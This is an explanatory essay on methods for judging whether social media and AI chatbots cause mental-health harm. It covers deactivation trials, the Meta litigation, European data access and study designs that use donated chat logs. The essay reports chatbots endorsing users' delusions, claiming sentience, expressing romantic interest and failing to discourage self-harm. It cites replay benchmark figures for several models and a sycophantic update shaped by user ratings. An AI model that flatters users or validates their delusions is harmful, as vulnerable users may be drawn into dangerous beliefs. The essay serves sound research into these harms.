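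These averages can't directly answer the claim that Instagram is dangerous for vulnerable teenagers, because all the participants were adults. The first trial also excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more to deactivate Facebook, so the people most attached to it were the least likely to take part. An exploratory analysis of the 2020 data suggests that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect, which fits the idea that some groups are harmed more. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one with a larger effect.

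Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the differences between individuals in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*. They asked 63 Dutch teenagers how they felt six times a day for a week. After scrolling through social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and the rest felt about the same. The study wasn't an experiment, and feeling a bit worse for an hour is much less serious than depression. But it shows why an average effect near zero is poor evidence about any particular teenager.

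Haidt also objects that such trials change one person's life at a time. A girl who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay may just miss the parties. She might be much better off if they all left together, but a trial of individuals would not detect this. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for the idea. University students wanted $47 on average to give up Instagram for a month if other students kept using it, but would have paid $10 for everyone to give it up, themselves included.

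This objection is much weaker for chatbots, because hardly anyone uses ChatGPT to avoid being left out by friends who are on it. Trials that take a chatbot away from individual users should be easier to interpret than the Facebook ones. But the trials so far have mostly given a chatbot to people who weren't attached to one, and nobody seems to have paid a large group of heavy users to stop for a month.

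### What Meta's own researchers found

In 2021, a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. The best-known slide reads, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The figure behind it was 32%, but the researchers had asked only girls who said they already had problems with body image. Facebook's own staff had confused a third of these girls with a third of all teen girls.

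The company pointed this out and added that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. Its objections were correct, though it made them only after the leak. The survey also recorded what girls thought Instagram had done to them, and they could have overestimated or underestimated the harm. A chatbot user's own account of a spiral is the same kind of evidence.

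Meta also ran an experiment. In 2020 it worked with the survey company Nielsen on "Project Mercury", which studied the effects of giving up Facebook for a week. According to documents that school districts obtained in a lawsuit, people who stopped using it felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

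Meta's worry that bad press had influenced the participants has some basis, since people who have read that Facebook is making them miserable may report feeling better as soon as they leave. The same objection applies to the trials by Allcott and colleagues, which also found an improvement, but those trials are public. The more important problem is that Meta alone could decide whether anyone would see its result, and AI companies can make the same choice about their own studies. If companies publish only the reassuring studies, the published record will look reassuring whatever the truth is.

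### What the jury in Los Angeles decided

A young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta, YouTube's owner Google, and other companies over depression and anxiety that she blamed on years of compulsive use of their platforms. Before a jury could hear the case, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had to decide whether the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation, including Twenge, could testify. In her ruling, *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025), Kuhl wrote that a judge making this decision under California law "does not resolve scientific controversies".

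Kuhl relied on a 2024 appeal about diesel exhaust and a type of lymphoma. The trial judge had excluded the experts because no published study had concluded that the exhaust causes the disease. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that the first victims of a new toxic product should not lose their day in court because the medical literature is incomplete. By contrast, in a 2023 case about a diabetes drug, the courts rejected an expert who relied on a single trial and ignored the other human studies. The trial's own investigators had warned that its result could be due to chance.

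If judges apply the same approach to chatbots, experts may be able to testify that chatbots can cause psychosis before any epidemiologist has shown it. A judge's decision to allow that testimony therefore wouldn't mean that research has established the claim.

Meta and Google also argued that any harm came from other people's videos and posts, and that Section 230 protected them from liability for that content. Judge Kuhl ruled in November 2025 that K.G.M. could sue over design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, but not over the content. Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) let the jury decide causation because of K.G.M.'s own testimony and an expert's opinion that such features could cause this kind of harm.

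Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows that the jury answered yes to all seven questions about Meta. On the two questions about causation, it found that Meta's negligence in the design or operation of Instagram was a "substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M., and that its failure to warn users was also a substantial factor. In its other answers, the jury found that Meta had been negligent, that it knew or should have known of the danger, and that a reasonable company would have given a warning. The jury also found against YouTube.

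The form had no question about how much of K.G.M.'s depression came from Instagram or what would have happened to her without it, and no questions about other users. According to Daily Journal, the jurors split 10 to 2 on the negligence questions, a large enough majority for a verdict in a California civil case.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment, with Meta to pay 70%, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. The 70% is Meta's share of a total split only between Meta and YouTube, so it doesn't show that the jurors blamed Instagram for 70% of the plaintiff's illness. The *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* required the two shares to add up to 100% and had no line for her family life, or for TikTok and Snapchat, whose owners had settled with her before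 the trial.

A day earlier, in a case that newspapers often mention together with K.G.M.'s, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's Unfair Practices Act and awarded $375 million. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, the state claimed that weak protections had let predators find and exploit children. The finding is serious, but it has no bearing on whether scrolling causes depression.

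In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July. A second trial would have been useful, because another jury might have weighed similar evidence differently. Kuhl had ruled that jurors in the later cases could hear about other possible causes of the plaintiffs' problems, such as sexual assault (Daily Journal, *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial*, 2026). But Meta settled with both teenagers chosen for the trial that began in late October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026), and the last remaining company also settled (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026).

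Meta had also agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every US state. After years of litigation and thousands of lawsuits, the Los Angeles court has reached one verdict about one young woman. The scientific argument about teenagers in general has hardly moved since before the trial. The lawsuits also revealed Project Mercury, which may be more useful to researchers than the verdict.

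### Access to data under European law

Researchers should be able to get data from large online platforms and search engines without waiting for a lawsuit or a leak, because Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives them two routes to it. These routes apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the first, a researcher applies to a national regulator, showing that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the results and can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, the company has to provide data that could help to detect or explain "systemic risks", which include risks to minors and to mental well-being. The second route is open to a wider group, including researchers at non-profits, but covers only publicly accessible data.

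On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The duties start to apply in January 2027, so no researcher has yet been able to use Article 40 to study it. It is also unclear how much researchers will be able to see. The Commission acted because of ChatGPT's web search feature, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat, which doesn't necessarily search the web. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messages.

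Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators disagree, researchers could get data on how ChatGPT cites newspapers but not on how it replies to someone who believes they are a prophet. The second route is unlikely to help, because conversations with a chatbot are private. These rules would not apply at all to a companion app with fewer than 45 million users in the EU, even if its users were intensely attached to it.

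If the regulators take the broader view, researchers could ask for figures that donated logs lack, such as how many messages ordinary users send and how often a given model endorsed an implausible belief. They could count messages without reading anyone's conversations. But to learn what happened to people afterwards, they would still have to link OpenAI's data to health records, which Article 40 does not give them access to.

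### Where chatbots differ from social media

The same Instagram post can reach a hundred thousand people, so researchers can often compare people who saw the same content without first having coders classify it. In principle, they could find other girls who saw the posts that Molly Russell saw and learn how they fared. A chatbot writes each reply for one user, so nobody else has received quite the same message. Researchers studying chat logs can therefore only compare kinds of message, and they depend on coders to decide, for example, that two different replies both endorsed a delusion.

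Separating what the user wanted from what the system supplied is also harder with a chatbot than with YouTube. YouTube recommends videos that exist regardless of what this viewer wants, and the viewer can ignore the recommendations. A chatbot composes its reply from what the user has just written. If someone asks for evidence that they are being watched and gets it, the request and the supply are in the same exchange, and the user's next message builds on both. The bots that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sent through YouTube only had to click. A bot that took a donor's place in a conversation would have to write what the donor would have written in response to a different reply, which no one knows.

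A chat log shows far more about the person than a record of social media activity does. The inquest into Molly Russell's death had the posts she liked but had to look elsewhere for evidence of what she was thinking. Adam Raine told ChatGPT what he was planning, and it replied. A reader of a chat log can see what the user believed before a reply and what they wrote after it. This is why the logs are so persuasive, and it is a real advantage over a list of posts that someone scrolled past.

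Who produced the content also matters in court. K.G.M.'s lawyers could not ask the jury to hold Meta liable for the posts she saw, because other people had made them, so they had to build their case on scrolling and autoplay. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. OpenAI still argues that Section 230 protects it, but if the courts reject that argument, lawyers in the chatbot cases will be able to present the most disturbing replies to a jury as the product that caused the harm.

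## Which study designs could draw causal conclusions from donated logs?

Nobody can rerun a donor's whole history with a better chatbot, but researchers can replace a single reply and see what another model would have written at that point. This is one of several ways to give donated logs the comparison they lack:

| What researchers compare | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Different models' replies to the same conversation | Would another chatbot have replied differently? |
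| Logs of harmed and unharmed users | Did harmed users get more of a certain kind of reply? |
| One person's log just before a crisis and earlier | What changed shortly before the crisis? |
| Users before and after a product change | Did the change affect how many people came to harm? |
| Logs and medical records of the same patients | Which came first, the illness or the chatbot use? |

### Giving another chatbot the same conversation

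Moore and colleagues used this replay method in *DelusionEval*, with logs from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. They searched for stretches of up to 20 messages in which the chatbot often showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, and eight team members checked the candidates by hand. This left 677 stretches with 12,591 messages. Only 589 of the stretches are unique, because some were used for more than one behaviour.

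At each of the user's messages, the researchers gave each of 16 models the real conversation up to that point and asked for one reply. GPT-5.1 judged whether the reply showed the behaviour, using the instructions from the earlier study of the logs. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original conversation. The table shows some of the results, and each percentage comes only from stretches chosen for that behaviour.

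| Who wrote the reply | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
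| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |

The original chatbot is a misleading baseline for judging newer models because the researchers picked stretches where it behaved badly. Almost any rerun would look better, even with the same model. The original replies endorsed delusions 85.4% of the time. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of those replies, but when the researchers ran it again, it endorsed delusions in only 36.7% of its replies. About 49 of the 84 percentage points between the original chatbot and GPT-5.4 therefore disappear without a newer model. The remaining 35 points are a fairer estimate of how much GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-4o.

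Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo (18.5%). Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm even less often than the original chatbot. Averages across behaviours hide such differences. Moore and colleagues give GPT-5.4 a "delusional" score of 15.6%, but most of that comes from replies with metaphysical themes (41.1%), which are less worrying than endorsing a delusion.

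Longer conversations made some results worse. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to suicidal users, and in 41.1% when it was also given the preceding 350 messages. These figures aren't fully comparable, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. However, in a separate analysis that accounted for the chatbot's earlier behavior, each additional 100 messages also reduced discouragement of harm by about four percentage points.

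Replay keeps the user and the conversation the same, so it provides good evidence that the choice of model changes the next reply. It assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would in the app, which may be wrong. The test left out ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, and the researchers replaced real names with invented ones, some with out-of-place professional titles, which a model could detect as signs of a test. They also reran a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the results don't show what the version from April 2025 would have written. The same model's behaviour can also change over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's behaviour in simulated conversations completely reversed between mid-August and early October 2025.

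A tested model also has to continue a conversation that might have gone differently if it had written the earlier replies. For example, a chatbot that would have objected at the second message might have to start from the eighteenth, after another model has agreed with the user throughout.

The biggest gap in replay is that the user's messages don't change in response to the new model's replies. If GPT-5.4 tells a user to stop and call a doctor, the next test still uses the message they wrote after GPT-4o encouraged them. The real person might have called the doctor, argued, or taken the theory to a more agreeable chatbot. Replay can therefore show that a safer reply was possible, which could matter in a lawsuit over a defective product, but it can't show that such a reply would have prevented the harm.

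### Finding unharmed users

In a case-control study, researchers start with people who came to harm (the cases), find similar people who did not (the controls), and compare what happened to each group beforehand. Doing this with chat logs would fill in the missing row in the earlier example of 20 donors.

The odds ratio comes out right even though researchers choose people by outcome. Imagine a million users, 200 of whom come to harm. One in ten of the harmed users joins the study, along with about one in 10,000 of the others:

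| | Harmed | Unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| All users: chatbot validated their beliefs | 160 | 199,840 |
| All users: chatbot did not | 40 | 799,960 |
| In the study: chatbot validated their beliefs | 16 | 20 |
| In the study: chatbot did not | 4 | 80 |

odds ratio in the study = (16 × 80) ÷ (4 × 20) = 16

The odds ratio among all million users is also 16, because choosing people by outcome shrinks both numbers in a column by the same proportion, and the proportions cancel. But choosing people this way distorts the risk. In the study, 16 of the 36 people with a validating chatbot came to harm (44%), but the true risk is 0.08%.

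For a harm this rare, the design needs far fewer people than a trial, which would need hundreds of thousands. With 120 people, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 5 to 53, which is wide but well above 1.

Willingness to donate can still ruin the result. The proportions cancel only if, among harmed people, those with a validating chatbot are as likely to donate as those without one, and the same is true of unharmed people. In general:

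observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (h₁ ÷ h₀) ÷ (u₁ ÷ u₀)

Here h₁ is the chance that a harmed person donates if the chatbot validated them, and h₀ is the chance if it did not. The same chances for an unharmed person are u₁ and u₀. Suppose validation makes no difference to harm, so the true odds ratio is 1. Suppose also that harmed people are four times as likely to donate if the chatbot validated them, perhaps because they blame it, while unharmed people are equally likely to donate either way. The study will then find an odds ratio of 4.

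Researchers could reduce this bias by paying all participants and advertising a study of chatbot use in general, as Zhang and colleagues did with Character.AI users. Getting permission from a large panel before anyone falls ill would be better still. At the rate assumed earlier, 25 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, a panel would need about 80,000 people to include 20 new cases in a year. That would be expensive, but Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, suggests that Congress consider funding long-term studies, since much of the current evidence comes from short studies or from the companies.

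The controls should have used the same product in the same months, and about as heavily. They should also have told the chatbot something implausible, so that it had a chance to endorse it. But matching on how heavily people used the product leaves out of the estimate any harm that flattery does by keeping them talking. And researchers can match only on what they know, so an unrecorded family history of psychosis could still explain the result.

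Coders shouldn't know who came to harm, since someone who knows that a user died may judge the chatbot's replies more harshly. The logs will often reveal this, for example when a user mentions being in hospital. Researchers could end each harmed user's log before the crisis and cut the matched control's log at the same date.

Nobody seems to have done a causal study with chat logs. The closest attempt is the matched comparison of Replika users by Yuan and colleagues, but they used Reddit posts, so they couldn't see what the chatbot wrote.

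### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled study compares the period just before a crisis with an earlier period in the same person's log. Traits that stay the same across both periods, such as family history, can't by themselves explain a difference between them. The design doesn't need logs from unharmed users, so researchers could try it with the logs they already have, provided the messages have timestamps and somebody knows when the crisis began.

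Suppose researchers check 20 donors' logs for all-night conversations in the week before each donor's crisis and in a week two months earlier. If 12 donors had one only in the week before the crisis and three had one only in the earlier week, the odds ratio is 12 ÷ 3 = 4. The other five, who had one in both weeks or in neither, don't affect the ratio.

A link between all-night conversations and crises could mean that the conversations cause crises, or that early mania led to the conversations before anyone recognized a crisis. The design assumes that the illness had not yet affected how the person used the chatbot. Researchers could instead compare earlier weeks, from before the first sleepless night or strange message, but the early signs of psychosis can be subtle and last for months, so the illness may have affected those weeks too.

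Chatbot use can also grow because people get used to the product or because it gains new features. Researchers could check for this in the logs of unharmed users over the same dates. If all-night conversations became twice as common among those users, the odds ratio of 4 would fall to 2.

A self-controlled study works best for a trigger that acts quickly, such as a sleepless night. It would probably miss harm from a year of steady flattery, because the earlier weeks would contain as much flattery as the last one.

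### When the company changes the chatbot

A change to a chatbot can serve as a natural experiment, because it alters what people are exposed to for reasons unrelated to their health. The obvious candidate is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) summarises OpenAI's explanation that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

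To use the update this way, researchers would need daily counts of outcomes such as emergency visits for psychosis or suicidal crises, ideally with a note of which chatbot each patient used. They would also have to assume that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, which is doubtful because ChatGPT's memory feature arrived in the same month.

The update was also very short. Suppose it lasted four days and a health system could identify 10 million ChatGPT users among its patients. At 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, we would expect about 27 of these users to fall ill in any four days. If the update doubled their risk and the extra 27 cases all appeared within those four days, the increase would be easy to detect. If the extra cases came to light over three months, they would be hard to distinguish from chance variation, because we would expect about 616 other cases in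 that time, give or take about 25.

OpenAI may be able to draw stronger causal conclusions, because companies often try an update on a random share of users before releasing it to everyone. This amounts to a randomised trial if the company records who got the update. The company would still see only what people typed, unless it could link accounts to medical records. Donated logs with dates and model labels could help answer the narrower question of whether the chatbot flattered the same person more after the update than in the week before.

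Retiring a model is a longer-lasting change, but its effects are harder to interpret. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) dates ChatGPT's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as the default to August 2025, and the end of developers' access to GPT-4o to February 2026. After an outcry, OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. Users who lose a flattering chatbot also lose a companion, and they may feel worse at first, as people often do when they give up smoking. A rise in distress after August 2025 would therefore not show that GPT-4o had been good for anyone.

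*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of distress. It listed 30 changes to chatbots that people used for companionship, from feature removals to shutdowns, and analysed 19 of them using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. For each change, the model estimated the trend over the 90 days before it and any jump in the two weeks after. The model also used posts from communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes in what people were writing elsewhere.

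In the days after a typical change, the odds that software classified a post as anxious rose by 10.1%. The odds that it classified a post as containing suicidal language rose by 11.5%, although the 95% interval for that estimate just includes no change. The rise in suicidal language was larger when the change removed something that had sustained the relationship.

However, Do and colleagues generally included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly to it or if people had lost access altogether. This is selection on the outcome again, but of events instead of people. Some of the rise may also come from upset users who had rarely posted before. The study measures distress at losing or changing a chatbot, which is a different harm from the delusions in the donated logs. The April 2025 update is on the list of 30, but the main results are averages across many changes. No study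 seems to have compared any of these product changes with hospital records.

### Linking logs to medical records

UCSF (2026) announced in January that its psychiatrists and Stanford researchers would analyse the chat logs of patients with mental illness and compare them with the patients' histories and treatment records. They planned to start later that year. Neither university seems to have announced that the study has begun, and there are no published results.

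With dates for diagnoses, drugs and hospital stays, the researchers could check whether a patient stopped taking an antipsychotic before or after the chatbot began agreeing with their delusions. But Sarma says in López González that the hope is to find markers in the logs that predict an acute crisis, so that companies could restrict access or alert a child's parents. A marker can be useful for this without being a cause. For example, the showers that Sarma's patient takes when becoming manic would be a good warning sign, even though they don't cause the mania.

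To draw a causal conclusion, the researchers would also need logs from patients who used chatbots heavily and did not get worse. They would have to assume that patients who agree to share their logs resemble those who refuse, but patients who are paranoid about being watched seem especially likely to refuse. The results might not apply to people who never see a psychiatrist.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, propose a larger system in which clinicians would file brief reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and ideally link these to later admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Their main argument for linkage is that people in very different mental states can write similar things, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They also suggest supervised, low-risk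 experiments in which volunteers try chatbots with different levels of sycophancy, which would provide some evidence about how users respond.

Morrin and colleagues expect such a system to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Reports of suspected cases can't do that alone, so clinics would also have to ask seemingly unaffected patients about their chatbot use.

Linkage also carries a high privacy risk. The proposal requires anonymised data, secure research environments and strict limits on access, but a long chat log is very hard to anonymise. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used software to remove names, then had eight people check stretches of about 20 messages. They did not release the longer versions because they couldn't reliably remove everything that might identify someone. Attaching a medical record to the log would make the person even easier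 to identify.

### Reporting harm as doctors report side effects

Drug regulators collect reports without waiting for a complete study. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* explains that regulators distinguish an adverse event, which is anything bad that happens after someone takes a medicine, from an adverse reaction, which the medicine is at least reasonably suspected of causing. Doctors can therefore report an event without first establishing the cause. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes similar language for chatbots, in place of "AI-induced psychosis".

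Psychiatric drugs are the closest comparison to chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the drugs' side effects are often subjective, slow to appear and hard to separate from the illness. US regulators collect individual reports in a database and can use the Sentinel System to check a suspicion against health data from large numbers of patients. Chatbot researchers have individual reports but no comparable system for checking them.

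The American Medical Association asked Congress for adverse-event reporting on chatbots in April 2026 (MedCity News, 2026). Existing reporting duties are limited. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a California law that requires reports on companion chatbots to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that New York's reporting law, which starts in 2027, covers only a few leading developers and catastrophic harms.

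The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from July, would go further by making companies report "material adverse incidents" every year to the National Institutes of Health and the Federal Trade Commission. The reports would contain only anonymous totals, broken down by type of incident and age group. This protects privacy well, but companies wouldn't have to report how many people used the chatbot or which model they used, so researchers couldn't calculate a rate or compare versions. The bill also covers only incidents that involve a crisis or a high-stakes decision. Its definition of a crisis mentions suicide, violence and medical emergencies but not delusions, so an episode like Allan Brooks's might not count.

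Publicity affects every system that relies on people to come forward. According to Mills Rodrigo, the Human Line Project's collection grew from 350 cases in March 2026 to almost 450 stories by June, and the increase could reflect more harm, more users or more news coverage. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found that press coverage concentrates on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. Readers may therefore be quicker to report those outcomes than others, such as a middle-aged man losing his savings.

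Drug regulators partly get around the lack of a denominator by comparing the mix of reports about different products, but publicity can distort this comparison too. Suppose two chatbots each have 100 reports, 20 of them about delusions. Newspapers then link one chatbot to delusions, and its users who have delusions become four times as likely to file a report. Delusions now make up 80 of its 160 reports, or 50%, compared with 20% for the other chatbot, although neither has become more dangerous.

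Incident databases can also state a finding with more certainty than its source did. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classifies the Danish study of patient records as an incident on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening illness, which the study did not establish. Anyone counting entries would also treat 38 patients as one event, and might count some of them again if they appeared in a case report.

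Some privacy rules could make better reporting harder. The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a Senate bill from June 2026, would let companies use data from their crisis-response systems only to help the user it came from, and bar them from sharing it with almost anyone else. Parents have good reason to want that protection, but on a plain reading the bill would also stop a company from giving researchers the records that show how a child's crisis developed.

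Other missing information is much less sensitive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) identifies better exposure data as one of the main needs of incident monitoring. Companies could publish how many people used each version of a model each week, and doctors could include in their reports which version a patient used and when symptoms began. Researchers could then check, without reading anyone's conversations, whether cases rose and fell with use of a particular version.
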